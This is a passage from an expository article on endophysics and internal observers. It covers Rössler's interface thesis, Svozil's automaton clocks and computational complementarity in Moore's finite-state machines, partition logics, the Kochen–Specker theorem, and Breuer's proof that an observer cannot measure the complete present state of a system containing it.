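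The same gap weakens his answer to the physicist John Bell. Bell proved that in any theory where influences travel only from place to place, measurements on two distant particles can agree only to a limited extent. In a common form of the test, experimenters combine their results into a number that cannot exceed 2 in such a theory. Quantum mechanics allows about 2.83, and experiments have found values above 2. Rössler's world is local, but he thought it escaped Bell's theorem because its quantum effects exist only on the interface, not objectively.

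However, the inhabitants can write their results in a notebook, calculate the number and write that down too. These marks are physical states that the programmer can read. As long as the inhabitants choose their measurements independently of the particles' hidden states, the number in the notebook will not exceed 2 except by statistical accident. To observe 2.8, they would have to see 2.8 where the notebook has 2. This agrees with Rössler's claim that documents would not help, but an illusion that never affects what anyone writes down cannot explain why physicists publish values above 2.

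### Testing for an interface

Rössler listed five features of quantum mechanics that people in our world might regard with suspicion, because each gives the observer a special role. He called them privileges and named each after a physicist. Niels Bohr's privilege is that an experimenter's decision to measure position or momentum settles which of the two becomes real. Werner Heisenberg's is the freedom to choose where to put the cut between observer and object, and John Wheeler's is the freedom to make Bohr's choice after the event. Hugh Everett's is that a conscious observer finds exactly one world, and John Bell's is the ability to create correlations over long distances. Rössler asserted that his model world has counterparts to all five.

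He also thought it "not completely impossible" that inhabitants could find out what lies behind their impression of the world, using what he called meta-experiments. This need not contradict his claim that the impression is uncorrectable. Inhabitants might discover that their view is distorted without being able to remove the distortion, just as a person can measure the two lines in an optical illusion, find that they are equal and still see one as longer.

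Little of the programme became testable, though Rössler said that it could be tested. In 1990 he published a paper titled *Einstein Completion of Quantum Mechanics Made Falsifiable*. Wordtrade's description of his 1998 book *Endophysics* names two predicted features of the world on the interface, "observer privateness" and "invisible change", and adds that experiments to expose them "can be suggested". A decisive experiment would need a result that differs from what ordinary quantum mechanics predicts. Rössler could not derive such a result because he had no way to calculate the interface, and a feature that merely fits quantum mechanics is no evidence for his account of where that feature comes from.

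### Observers in a uniform medium

Toffoli had approached the internal observer from the theory of computing in 1978, without making claims about quantum mechanics. He was interested in uniform media, such as cellular automata, in which every place obeys the same rule. Such a medium can act as a "host" for many different "guest" systems. An engineer can make a new machine by setting the cells' starting values instead of building new hardware, much as one loads a program into a general-purpose computer.

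In the three-cell world, A is the observer because, under that world's law, only A copies B. In a uniform medium, the same law applies to every cell, so an observer differs from its surroundings only in its pattern of values. Any rule that lets one pattern record another must also apply everywhere, including inside the observer.

*Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) shows how to draw the interface in this setting by choosing a block of cells as the observer. The values inside the block are the observer's internal state, and the neighbouring cells are its input. If each cell responds only to itself and its two neighbours, an observer that occupies cells 10 to 14 has cells 9 and 15 as its inputs. If cell 15 is counted as part of the observer, the input on that side moves to cell 16. The law is the same in both cases, so whoever describes the system chooses the interface. But some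 choices are more useful than others, because many blocks keep no record of anything. If the observer is a moving pattern, the block has to move with it.

### Clocks and frames in a cellular automaton

Svozil (2009) works out such a case in full in *Time generated by intrinsic observers*, which first appeared in 1996. The observers have to construct their own space and time. Svozil builds a clock from two mirrors, a signal that travels back and forth between them at one cell per step, and a counter that adds one after each round trip. As in the earlier example with clocks A and B, observers who move along the row of cells set their clocks differently from observers at rest.

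The distances the signal travels determine the size of the difference. Let two stations, A and B, be *a* cells apart, and let both move to the right at speed *v*. A signal from A must catch up with B, which takes *a*/(1 − *v*) steps. On the way back, A moves toward the signal, so the return takes only *a*/(1 + *v*) steps. With *a* = 8 and *v* = 1/3, the trips take 12 steps and 6 steps. The moving observers assume that both trips took equally long, so they place the signal's arrival at B halfway through the round trip, which is step 9 by the programmer's count rather than step 12.

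Svozil then requires that the signal have speed 1 for every observer and that steady motion look steady to all of them. He obtains the Lorentz transformation of relativity theory,

*t*′ = (*t* − *vx*)/√(1 − *v*²), *x*′ = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²),

where *x* and *t* are the programmer's coordinates and *x*′ and *t*′ those of the moving observers. In the example, the signal reaches B at *x* = 12 and *t* = 12, which gives 8.49 for both *x*′ and *t*′. For the moving observers it has covered 8.49 units of distance in 8.49 units of time, so its speed is 1, as required.

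Svozil does not claim to have derived relativity. The formulas come from conventions about clocks, and the automaton's law need not treat all moving observers alike. A clock with mirrors 8 cells apart completes a round trip in 16 steps at rest. If the mirrors stay 8 cells apart while moving at 1/3 of a cell per step, a round trip takes 18 steps. Resting observers then find that the moving clock runs slow, but moving observers who use their own clock as the standard find that the resting clock keeps perfect time. By comparing results, the two groups could discover which of them is at rest. In relativity, each group finds the other's clock slow by the same factor. For that to happen here, the automaton's law would have to bring the moving mirrors to about 7.5 cells apart. The inhabitants' ignorance of who is at rest therefore depends on how their world moves solid bodies, and not only on their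 being inside it.

Observers can also synchronise their clocks with slower signals. Casti had imagined creatures that perceive only sound and regard its speed as an absolute limit. Suppose sound travels at half a cell per step and light at one cell per step, and the creatures apply the formulas of relativity with the speed of sound in place of the speed of light. When they discover light, creatures moving at 0.3 cells per step calculate that a flash covering 10 cells in 10 steps arrived 2.5 units of time before it left. If signals could really travel into the past, a creature could decide to send one only if it had not already received the reply, which would lead to a contradiction.

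The programmer sees no mystery, because the flash arrives ten steps after it leaves. If a mirror returns the flash, it also gets back after it left, as measured by the sender's own clock. Svozil concludes that such a paradox may reveal a fault in how the creatures constructed space and time, rather than show that faster signals are impossible. Their rules worked when sound was their only signal, but failed when a new kind of signal crossed the interface.

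Anyone can check these results with pencil and paper, unlike Rössler's claims about quantum mechanics. Svozil's observers and the small machines he used to study complementarity are simple enough that we can know their whole interface. In those machines, one test destroys the information another would have revealed.

### Reception

A school of theoretical biologists in Japan developed a related idea called *internal measurement*. The biophysicist Koichiro Matsuno introduced it in 1985, and Yukio-Pegio Gunji developed it further. They regard living things as natural internal observers that are about the same size as what they observe. For example, an enzyme that binds only molecules of a certain shape in effect measures that shape, and binding changes both the enzyme and the molecule. Rössler compares the inside view with a finished description from outside. But for Matsuno and Gunji, each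 measurement alters the system and so leads to another measurement, and they see development and evolution as this continuing process. Matsuno also connected internal measurement with quantum entanglement and with long-lived quantum states in cells. Only experiments on cells could support these claims, since an observer can be inside a system without any quantum effects.

Kaneko and Tsuda, in *Constructive Complexity and Artificial Reality*, point out that slightly changing how a chaotic system is encoded can drastically change the resulting description. A standard example is the rule *x*′ = 4*x*(1 − *x*), which, starting from 0.30, gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02. An instrument that shows 1 when *x* is above one half and 0 otherwise reads 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, and in the long run its readings are statistically the same as the tosses of a fair coin. With the threshold at three quarters, the readings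 are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and a 1 never follows a 1, because any value above three quarters leads to one below it. Two inhabitants with these instruments would write down different laws for the same world. This supports the modest part of Rössler's thesis, that regularities can depend on the interface, without relying on identical particles or time reversal.

Endophysics also attracted people outside physics. The essay collection *Inside Versus Outside* has chapters on ecology, evolution and perception alongside those on physics. Weibel applied the idea to electronic art, such as closed-circuit video installations in which viewers see themselves among the exhibits. He adopted Rössler's thesis that people interact only with the interface to the world, a much broader claim than any of the models could support.

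More recent authors have returned to Rössler's larger ambition. *Ruliology* (2023) connects his interface with the work of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who treats all possible computations as a single object, the Ruliad. In this view, observers are limited parts of the Ruliad that sample it from within, and no operation could measure the whole. Poletti (2025), in *Some Philosophical Remarks on Unobservability*, argues that quantum mechanics follows necessarily from limits on what can be known, even in a deterministic, non-chaotic classical world. If so, the complicated observer Rössler tried to build would be unnecessary. A fully worked-out model of what observers can learn in a deterministic world of particles appeared only in 2024 and 2026, more than thirty years after Rössler described the problem as unsolved.

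## Finite-state machines under test, and machines that evaluate themselves

Rössler could not calculate what the observer in his gas would see, but anyone can work out everything that tests reveal about a machine with only three or four states. In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore studied such machines by imagining an experimenter who knows how a machine works but not which state it is in. The experimenter enters inputs, watches the outputs and tries to infer the machine's starting state. Moore wanted a simple model of *complementarity*, the feature of quantum mechanics that prevents anyone from making exact measurements of certain pairs of properties, such as an electron's position and momentum, at the same time.

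Moore's machines are *finite-state machines*, which have finitely many states and whose present state and input determine the next state and the output. Textbooks usually give these machines a fixed starting state. A ticket machine, for example, starts with no coins inserted. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, point out that this convention does not suit Moore's question, and they rebuild part of the theory for machines that may start in any state.

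### A machine with three states

Svozil describes what is arguably the simplest machine with complementarity. It has states 1, 2 and 3, and its inputs have the same three numbers. Each input works like a guess at the state. The output is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the machine then moves to the state that the experimenter guessed. For state *s* and input *i*,

output(*s*, *i*) = 1 if *s* = *i*, and 0 otherwise; next state(*s*, *i*) = *i*.

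| Starting state | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | output 1, go to 1 | output 0, go to 2 | output 0, go to 3 |
| 2 | output 0, go to 1 | output 1, go to 2 | output 0, go to 3 |
| 3 | output 0, go to 1 | output 0, go to 2 | output 1, go to 3 |

Input 1 divides the possible starting states into {1} and {2, 3}. Such a division into groups that do not overlap is a *partition*. Input 2 gives the partition {2}, {1, 3}, and input 3 gives {3}, {1, 2}.

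Suppose the machine starts in state 3 and the experimenter enters 1. The output is 0, so the experimenter knows that the machine started in state 2 or 3. Entering 2 first would have distinguished these cases, but the machine is now in state 1 whichever of the two it started in, so later inputs can't distinguish them. If all three starting states are equally likely, an experimenter who enters 1 first can name the right one only two times in three, because an output of 1 identifies state 1 but an output of 0 leaves two equally likely states.

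A second machine in the same unknown state would remove the difficulty. The experimenter enters 1 into one machine and 2 into the other. Both machines started in state 1 if the outputs are 1 and 0, in state 2 if they are 0 and 1, and in state 3 if both are 0. Moore already knew that complementarity disappears when the experimenter has enough copies. Svozil considers the single machine the relevant case for physics, because nobody can copy a photon or electron in an unknown quantum state.

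The experimenter loses information only about the past. After entering 1, he knows that the machine is in state 1 and can predict every later output. In quantum mechanics, by contrast, no way of preparing an electron makes the results of spin measurements along three different directions all certain. The machine therefore reproduces one part of complementarity, because one test can destroy the information another would have revealed, but it doesn't limit what the experimenter can know about the present.

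### Moore's four-state machine

Moore's example has four states, two inputs and a lamp that is lit only in state 4. The experimenter can see the lamp before entering an input.

| State | Lamp | After input 0 | After input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

For any two of these states, some experiment tells them apart. Input 0 separates 1 from 2, for example, because the lamp comes on only if the machine started in 1. But an experiment that begins with 0 can never separate 1 from 3, because both lead to state 4, and an experiment that begins with 1 can never separate 1 from 2, because both lead to state 3. So if the machine starts in state 1, no experiment can establish this. Choosing later inputs based on earlier outputs does not help, because the lamp is off in states 1, 2 and 3, and the experimenter must choose the first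 input without knowing which of them the machine is in.

Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, distinguish two grades of complementarity, and the two machines show one each. In Moore's machine, no experiment separates state 1 from all the others. In the three-state machine, each state has an experiment that singles it out, namely guessing that state, but no single experiment identifies the machine's state in every case. Some machines, such as one that outputs the number of its state, have neither limitation.

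Even small machines are laborious to check, because there are about 312 million ways to fill in the table for a machine with five states, two inputs and a lamp. Calude, Mills and Mills (2004), in *A uniform approach to test computational complementarity*, designed an algorithm that tests for both grades of complementarity and ran it on all five-state binary machines on an ordinary desktop computer.

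Svozil calls complementarity a generic property of all computational universes, because any general-purpose computer can simulate a machine that has it. His argument shows that such machines can exist in any of these universes, but not that complementarity is unavoidable for the inhabitants, because a general-purpose computer can also simulate the machine that displays its own state.

### Differences that no test reveals

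Some differences between states remain hidden no matter how many copies of the machine the experimenter has. Calude and colleagues give the example of a two-state machine that always outputs 0 and never leaves the state it starts in. A one-state machine that always outputs 0 behaves identically. They prove that every finite-state machine has a smallest equivalent, found by merging all states that respond alike to every sequence of inputs. This smallest machine is unique except for the names of its states.

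An experimenter who has only inputs and outputs can at best identify this smallest machine. No test can reveal the extra states, just as no measurement inside Boscovich's universe can reveal its absolute size. Complementarity is a different limit. In the three-state machine and in Moore's machine, every difference between states shows up in some test, but the experimenter cannot carry out all the tests on one copy.

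### A logic of tests

Svozil and Martin Schaller used these partitions to build a logic. A proposition about the starting state, such as "the machine started in 1 or 3", corresponds to a set of states, here {1, 3}. An experiment decides the proposition if the set consists of one or more whole groups from the experiment's partition. Input 2 decides {1, 3}, but input 1 does not, because an output of 0 leaves both states 2 and 3 possible.

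The propositions that a single experiment decides obey ordinary logic. Joining the logics of several experiments wherever they share a proposition gives a *partition logic*. The three inputs of the three-state machine share only the impossible proposition, the empty set, and the certain one, {1, 2, 3}. Between these lie three pairs of opposites: {1} and {2, 3}, {2} and {1, 3}, {3} and {1, 2}. Mathematicians call this structure MO₃.

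Ordinary logic uses the same eight propositions for a machine with three states, but it recognises more implications between them. For example, "the machine started in 1" ordinarily implies "the machine did not start in 2". Schaller and Svozil (1994), in *Partition Logics of Automata*, count an implication only if one experiment can decide both statements. Input 1 decides the first statement and input 2 decides the second, but no single experiment decides both, so MO₃ does not contain this implication.

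As a result, MO₃ breaks the *distributive law*, according to which

*a* and (*b* or *c*) = (*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*).

Let *a* be "started in 1", *b* "started in 2" and *c* "did not start in 2". Since *b* or *c* is always true, the left side is *a*. On the right side, "*a* and *b*" is impossible, because the machine cannot have started in two states. In a partition logic, "*a* and *c*" has to be a proposition that implies both *a* and *c*, and in MO₃ only the impossible proposition does, whereas in ordinary logic "*a* and *c*" would equal *a*. The right side is therefore impossible, so the two sides differ.

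Spin measurements on an electron along three directions have the same structure. Each measurement has two opposite results, and no single measurement can answer a question about two of the directions. This similarity encouraged people to hope that machines could help explain quantum mechanics. But MO₃ describes what an experimenter can establish with one test of the three-state machine. Anyone who opens the machine finds it in one definite state, and statements about that state obey the distributive law.

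The same logic can arise when observation does not disturb the object. In *Finite automata models of quantized systems*, Svozil describes an urn of black balls, each printed with a red, a green and a blue digit. Type 1 balls have a red 0, type 2 a green 0 and type 3 a blue 0, and all the other digits are 1. A person wearing red glasses sees only the red digit, which separates type 1 from the others, just as input 1 separates state 1. The partitions and the logic are the same as those of the three-state machine, but looking at a ball does not change it. Complementarity appears only because a rule limits each person to one pair of glasses. We cannot tell from the logic alone whether nature imposes such a rule or a test alters the object.

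A logic may look ordinary even when complementarity is present. Schaller and Svozil consider a machine with four states and six experiments, each of which identifies two of the states but cannot distinguish the other two. Joining the six partitions gives the ordinary logic of four states. Yet no experiment decides both "1 or 2" and "1 or 3", since that would require separating all four states. Determining which questions exclude each other therefore requires the list of experiments as well as the logic.

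### Undoing a test

Each input sends all three of the machine's states to the same state, so the machine's law is irreversible. If someone built the machine from atoms, which obey reversible laws, information about its earlier state would pass into other parts of the machine or into its surroundings, as in Landauer's account of erasure. An experimenter who controlled all of these might be able to run the machine backwards and test it again.

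Svozil argues that the environment determines whether the experimenter can restore the machine and still keep the first result. If he can copy that result to a safe place, he can restore the machine and apply a different test, which is as good as having many copies of the machine. But if the environment is also reversible, Svozil holds that no place is safe, because restoring the machine requires undoing everything else, including the record.

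The second half of this argument needs another assumption, because copying onto a blank register is reversible, as Bennett pointed out in discussing Maxwell's demon. Suppose a reversible version of the machine starts in state 3. The experimenter enters 1, copies the output 0 into a blank cell, and then runs the machine backwards together with every other part that received information from it. The machine is again in state 3, and the cell still contains the 0. The experimenter can now enter 2, which also gives 0, and conclude that the machine started in state 3. In a reversible classical world, complementarity therefore persists only if the experimenter lacks blank memory or cannot control all the parts. In quantum mechanics, by contrast, copying a result prevents the experimenter from restoring the original state unless the result was certain beforehand.

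### Interactive logic

Moore's work grew into a branch of computer science and lost its connection with physics. According to Svozil, Finkelstein rediscovered Moore's paper and coined the term *computational complementarity*. He and S. R. Finkelstein introduced it in 1983, together with what they called an "interactive logic". This logic describes a system C that studies another system S by acting on it, which may falsify the statement about S that C is checking.

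Suppose, for example, that the three-state machine S is in state 3 and C enters 1. The output 0 confirms the statement "S is not in state 1", but the same input has moved S to state 1, so the statement is now false. The paradox disappears if one distinguishes statements about S before the interaction from statements about S after it, and has rules for translating between them.

For these rules, the Finkelsteins generalised a *Galois connection*, which John von Neumann had used for a similar paradox in quantum theory. It is a matched pair of translations in opposite directions. For a machine, one translation can take a statement about the state before an input to the strongest statement that must be true afterwards. The other takes a statement about the later state to the weakest condition on the earlier state that guarantees it. For input 1, "S is not in state 1" translates forwards into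 "S is in state 1". The later statement "S is in state 2" translates backwards into an impossible condition, because no starting state leads there.

In such a logic, the order of two tests can matter. If S starts in state 1 and C enters 1 and then 2, S responds to input 1 with 1, but if C enters 2 first, S responds to input 1 with 0. Order also matters in quantum mechanics, where measuring position and then momentum differs from measuring momentum first. The Finkelsteins found that some classical machines have measurable quantities whose algebra resembles Heisenberg's, and they thought some quantum effects in nature could conceivably arise from this kind of interaction.

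### When the tester is part of the machine

In all these examples, the tester is separate from the machine. Moore's experimenter knows the whole table, has as much memory as he needs and never has to describe himself. His only restriction is that he has to work through the machine's inputs and outputs. Someone else could see its state directly if the machine were, in Calude and Calude's phrase, "screwed open". Moore's uncertainty therefore comes from limited access and doesn't depend on the tester being part of the system.

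Finkelstein was also interested in observers who are part of what they observe. Rössler reports that Finkelstein had sketched a discrete, "holistic" physics, in which the limits that quantum theory and relativity place on observation both come from our lack of access to the whole. Rössler says Finkelstein later gave an explicit example of a finite-state machine that determines its own state internally and gets it wrong. Rössler's summary does not include the machine's table or explain how it evaluates itself, so it does not show whether a better design would avoid the error. Finkelstein's essay "Finite Physics" appeared in 1988 in *The Universal Turing Machine*, a collection that Rolf Herken edited.

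A machine that misjudges itself is easy to construct. One example is a single machine made up of the three-state machine and a tester that enters 1 and stores the conclusion. If the tested part starts in state 3, the input moves it to state 1, but the memory then contains "not in state 1", which was true only before the input. A tester that also uses the table can avoid this error by storing "now in state 1".

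The problem is harder if the machine's report is part of what it must describe. Suppose a machine has two data cells and a report cell, and the report should be 1 if the total number of 1s in all three cells is odd and 0 if it is even. If the data cells contain 1 and 0, a report of 0 makes the total odd and a report of 1 makes it even, so either report is wrong. Adding a second report cell solves the problem if the machine always writes the same digit in both. The reports then add zero or two 1s, which does not change whether the total is odd, so the machine can answer correctly whatever the data.

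Self-reference therefore leaves some questions about oneself answerable, and a single machine that gets its own state wrong may just be badly designed. Svozil (2016) compares measuring a state without disturbing it to Baron Munchausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The comparison fits a machine that must record its complete state, including the record itself. General proofs about self-measurement cover this case, and they do not depend on how the machine is built.

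### Could quantum effects arise this way?

The Finkelsteins' proposal requires more than a resemblance between two logics. In a machine, the hidden state determines the result of every experiment in advance, even those nobody carries out. In 1967, the mathematicians Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved that the results of quantum measurements cannot all be determined in this way.

Kochen and Specker considered a particle whose squared spin, in suitable units, is 0 along exactly one of any three perpendicular directions and 1 along the other two. A physicist can measure all three together. Suppose a hidden state fixes the value for every direction, regardless of which two other directions the physicist measures with it. One could then colour each direction red for 0 and green for 1, and any three perpendicular directions would include one red and two green. Kochen and Specker found a finite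 set of directions for which no such colouring exists.

In 1996, Adán Cabello and colleagues published a proof that requires only counting. It concerns a quantum system with four distinguishable states, such as the spins of two electrons. They chose 18 measurement results and grouped them into nine measurements of four results each, so that every result belongs to exactly two measurements. Each measurement must have exactly one of its four results. If a hidden state settles all the results in advance, it makes nine selections, one per measurement. But it must select or reject each result in both of that result's measurements, so the number of selections must be even. Since nine is odd, no such hidden state exists.

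A machine's starting state always provides the kind of assignment that these proofs exclude. The state belongs to exactly one group in each partition, and if two partitions share a group, the state is in that group in both or in neither. Schaller and Svozil proved that a logic of the kind they studied can come from a machine exactly when, for any two different propositions, some consistent assignment of true and false makes one true and the other false. MO₃ meets this condition, so a machine can reproduce the logic of an electron's spin along three directions, but Kochen and Specker's propositions do not meet it.

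Svozil remarks that Kochen and Specker's directions generate infinitely many properties and so correspond to no finite machine. But a machine with infinitely many states would also fail. The counting proof uses only 18 results, and each state of the machine would still have to select a number of them that is both odd and even.

The Finkelsteins knew of Kochen and Specker's theorem and described their machines as hidden-variable models that it did not cover. The theorem allows a machine whose answer to a question depends on the other questions asked along with it, but such a machine no longer has a hidden value for each property that an experiment merely reveals. Matthias Kleinmann and colleagues showed in 2011 that machines with a few states can reproduce the results of some sequences of quantum measurements that fall under the theorem. They also proved that for measurements on a pair of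 two-state particles, the machine may need more memory than the information the pair can carry. Svozil's statement that no finite automaton can model quantum contextuality is therefore correct for partition logics but too strong for machines in general.

Interaction also happens at a particular place, which causes difficulties with two distant particles. Calude and Calude suggest that the second grade of complementarity, found in the three-state machine, can serve as a toy model of the correlations between such particles. But if two machines have definite states and each responds only to its own input, Bell's theorem applies to them as it does to Rössler's local world. To match the correlations of real particles, testing one machine would have to change the distant machine as well.

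Svozil tried a different kind of machine, whose state consists of one question and its answer, so it contains no answers to questions that nobody has asked. If the experimenter asks the stored question, the machine gives the stored answer. If he asks another, it answers at random and replaces the stored question and answer with the new ones. Asking the same question twice in a row therefore gives the same answer both times, as in quantum mechanics. The three-state machine lacks this property, because entering 1 twice from state 3 gives 0 and then 1.

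This machine does not explain quantum randomness, since Svozil had to put a random function into its definition, which he admits is inelegant. He speculates that the randomness might come from the environment, when it translates a question the machine cannot answer into one that it can. The machine's probabilities are also too simple to match those of quantum mechanics. An electron with spin up along one direction has a three in four chance of being measured as spin up along a direction 60 degrees away, whereas Svozil's two-answer machine would give each answer half the time.

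Finkelstein himself later wanted to do without a hidden state. In *Thinking Quantum* (1992), he proposed to "discard absolute reality" and describe physics by operations of input and output. This keeps the experimenter's inputs and outputs from Moore's machines but drops the table and the internal state. The Kochen–Specker theorem is no objection to this view, but under it a machine that always has a definite state can illustrate quantum mechanics only by analogy.

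## Why an observer cannot measure the complete present state of a system containing it

Moore's experimenter fails because his inputs change the state he is trying to identify. He would succeed with a machine that displayed its state. Thomas Breuer proved a limit that does not depend on such details. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) shows that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains him. The theorem applies to classical and quantum systems, whether or not their laws involve chance. The paper cites Rössler's "Endophysics" and Finkelstein's "Finite Physics", but its proof needs no particular model of an observer.

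### The proof

The three-cell world, with A as the observer, shows the idea. It has eight states, but A has only two records:

| Record in A | Possible states of the world |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
| 1 | 100, 101, 110, 111 |

Once A has copied B, knowing the law narrows the second row to 110 and 111. But A is the same in both, so it cannot distinguish them.

For the general proof, let *R*(*s*) be the observer's state when the whole system is in state *s*. In the three-cell world, *R*(110) = 1. Let *I*(*o*) be the set of states the observer infers the whole system could be in when its own state after the measurement is *o*. After A copies B, *I*(1) = {110, 111}. The observer can identify a state *s* if and only if *I*(*o*) = {*s*} for some *o*.

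Breuer's theorem needs these premises:

- **Proper part.** The observer is part of the system but not all of it, and at least two different states of the whole, *s*₁ and *s*₂, agree on the observer: *R*(*s*₁) = *R*(*s*₂).
- **Consistency.** What the observer infers must agree with its own state after the measurement. Every state in *I*(*o*) is therefore one in which the observer is in state *o*.

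Now suppose that the observer could identify both *s*₁ and *s*₂ exactly.

1. There would be a record *o*₁ with *I*(*o*₁) = {*s*₁} and a record *o*₂ with *I*(*o*₂) = {*s*₂}.
2. By consistency, *o*₁ = *R*(*s*₁) and *o*₂ = *R*(*s*₂).
3. Since *R*(*s*₁) = *R*(*s*₂), the two records are the same.
4. A single record would then have to imply both {*s*₁} and {*s*₂}, which is impossible because *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ.

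The same steps rule out a less exact distinction, in which one record is compatible with *s*₁ but not *s*₂ and another with *s*₂ but not *s*₁. The proof compares states at a single moment, so it holds whether or not chance affects how they change. It also does not assume that measuring disturbs anything, and A copies B without changing it.

An observer inside a classical system cannot measure the system's complete state because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent quantities, than the whole, as Mayburov explains in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse* (2008). In quantum mechanics, it is less obvious what state a part has when the whole is in a given state. Breuer made a further assumption about this and used it in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996) to derive a specifically quantum form of ignorance.

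### When an observer does know the whole state

A's value is trivially a correct record of itself, although the term "self-measurement" suggests that the observer is ignorant of itself. Similarly, *Logic meets Wigner's Friend (and their Friends)* (2023) finds no reason to deny that an observer can represent its own state if that state is its memory. But A lacks information about how it relates to the rest of the world. For example, it cannot tell whether it agrees with B, because it holds a 1 in both 100 and 110. Breuer derived a quantum counterpart of this limit: an observer cannot measure the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen correlations, described in 1935, between itself and an outside system.

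An observer can still know the complete present state in some cases. Suppose a world has four cells, and the observer consists of the first two and copies the other two into them. If the observer's cells both start at 0, the world has four possible starting states, which copying turns into 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. The observer's record, given by the first two digits, is different in each state, so an observer with the record 10 can conclude that the whole world, including its own cells, is in state 1010.

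This doesn't contradict Breuer's theorem, because the world has 16 states and the observer distinguishes only four. If the copying went wrong and left the world in 1011, the record would still be 10 and the conclusion about the last cell would be false, so something besides the record has to rule this state out. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) treats the observer's knowledge of how it started and how it interacted with the object as background information, which its record need not contain. With suitable background information, some observers in the paper's model can infer both their own complete state and the exact present state of another object.

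Under a reversible law, such complete knowledge requires the observer's memory to start blank. Since the law never merges two states, the observer needs at least as many records as there were possible starting states. The observer in the four-cell world has just enough, with four records for four starting states. If its own cells could have started with any values, there would have been 16 starting states, too many for four records. Real observers have far too few records. A camera's memory chip contains many more atoms than bits, so the camera could not record the exact state of even its own chip.

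### Cleverer codes and infinite observers

The consistency premise excludes any code in which a record is false every time it appears. For example, letting a 0 in A stand for the state 000 and a 1 for 001 would make each record stand for one complete state, but it does not escape the theorem. A holds a 0 in state 001, so a 1 in A would always be false.

Compression does not help either. A computer can often store a long file in a shorter one, but no method shortens every file. There are 1,024 files of ten bits and only 1,023 shorter ones, even counting the empty file. Compression works when some files are much more likely than others, and the record again does not contain that information.

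Adding a part that monitors the observer does not help either. If a new cell D watches A, the enlarged observer has four records, but the world now has 16 states, so each record still covers four of them. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) proved a theorem about physical interactions in general that severely restricts self-observation and self-control. They apply it to systems with a "meta-level" component, which observes or controls the rest, and find that giving this component extra capabilities does not remove the restriction.

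An infinite observer is a more serious challenge, because an infinite part can have as many states as the whole. For example, the observer could be the even-numbered cells in an endless row of cells numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one step, each even cell takes the value of the cell with half its number, so cell 2 takes the value of cell 1 and cell 4 takes the value of cell 2, while the odd cells keep their values. If the row started with 1, 0, 0, 1, then cells 2, 4, 6 and 8 now hold 1, 0, 0, 1. The even cells now contain the complete earlier state of the row, including their own earlier values.

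The even cells do not contain the row's present state. Cell 4 holds a 0 because cell 2 held a 0, but cell 2 now holds a 1. For the record to match the present state, each even cell would have to hold the current value of the cell it describes. Cells 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would all need the same value, as would cells 3, 6, 12 and so on. Some rows meet this condition, such as one that begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. In these rows, the observer has a correct description of the whole row, including itself.

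If cell 1 of that row is changed to 0 and all the other cells stay the same, the record also stays the same, because no even cell has changed, but it is now wrong about cell 1. Breuer's proof requires only a pair of states like these. It does not require the observer to have fewer states than the whole. The American philosopher Josiah Royce imagined a perfect map of England drawn on English soil, which would have to contain a map of itself, and so on without end. Even if someone could draw this map, moving a stone elsewhere in England would make it wrong without changing anything drawn on it.

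### Records of the past

The consistency premise applies only to the present. If a 1 in A means that the world *was* in state 001, A's current value does not contradict that, because A may have changed since. The infinite observer could therefore record the whole row's earlier state but could not distinguish all its present states.

A finite observer still cannot distinguish every past state of the whole system, because it has too few records. A's two records cannot distinguish eight past states, just as they cannot distinguish eight present ones. But an *object's* past state is often easier to know than its present state. Gonda and colleagues explain that an observer who knows an object's present state shares information with it, so the same information must exist in two places at once. One copy is enough to know a past state.

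Suppose A and B exchange their values. A then holds B's old value, and B holds A's. If nobody knows what A's old value was, A's record gives B's past value but no information about its present one. In *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024) describe a subtler case with particles, in which an observer measures an object's momentum and then its position. The observer can then know the object's exact state between the two measurements, but the second measurement has changed the momentum.

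### The diagonal argument

Others have reached similar conclusions by a diagonal argument, a type of proof that Georg Cantor made famous in the nineteenth century. In 1969 William Lawvere showed that several well-known diagonal arguments share one structure, which Noson Yanofsky presented in more elementary terms in 2003. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, applied Yanofsky's version to measurements that observers make on themselves.

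Suppose that an observer has three measurements, and that each can be applied to all three, itself included. The possible outcomes are 0 and 1:

| | Applied to 1 | Applied to 2 | Applied to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 |
| Measurement 2 | 1 | **1** | 0 |
| Measurement 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The diagonal contains the result of applying each measurement to itself: 0, 1, 1. Switching every digit gives 1, 0, 0. The new sequence differs from the first row in the first place, from the second row in the second, and from the third row in the third, so it isn't in the table.

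The same holds for a table of any size. Let *g*(*k*, *m*) be the outcome of measurement *k* applied to *m*, and let δ be the function that switches outcomes. The new row is

*u*(*m*) = δ(*g*(*m*, *m*)).

If *u* were row *k* of the table, then *u*(*k*) would equal *g*(*k*, *k*). But by definition *u*(*k*) = δ(*g*(*k*, *k*)), so δ would leave *g*(*k*, *k*) unchanged. This is impossible if δ has no *fixed point* (a value it leaves unchanged).

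Svozil interprets δ as the disturbance a measurement causes. He assumes that nobody can measure a property without changing it, so δ changes every possible outcome. Under this assumption, none of the available measurements can yield *u*, which limits the observer's ability to inspect itself.

The argument depends mainly on the physical assumption. For any such table with at least two outcomes, we can define a function that changes every outcome and use it to construct a row missing from the table. The missing row limits an observer only if something in the world actually makes those changes. Suppose instead that the disturbance turns 0 into 1 but leaves 1 alone, and that the third measurement gives 1, 1, 1. The diagonal is still 0, 1, 1, and the disturbance turns it into 1, 1, 1, which is already in the table as the third measurement. In the three-cell world, A copies B without any disturbance,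 so Svozil's argument does not apply, although Breuer's theorem does.
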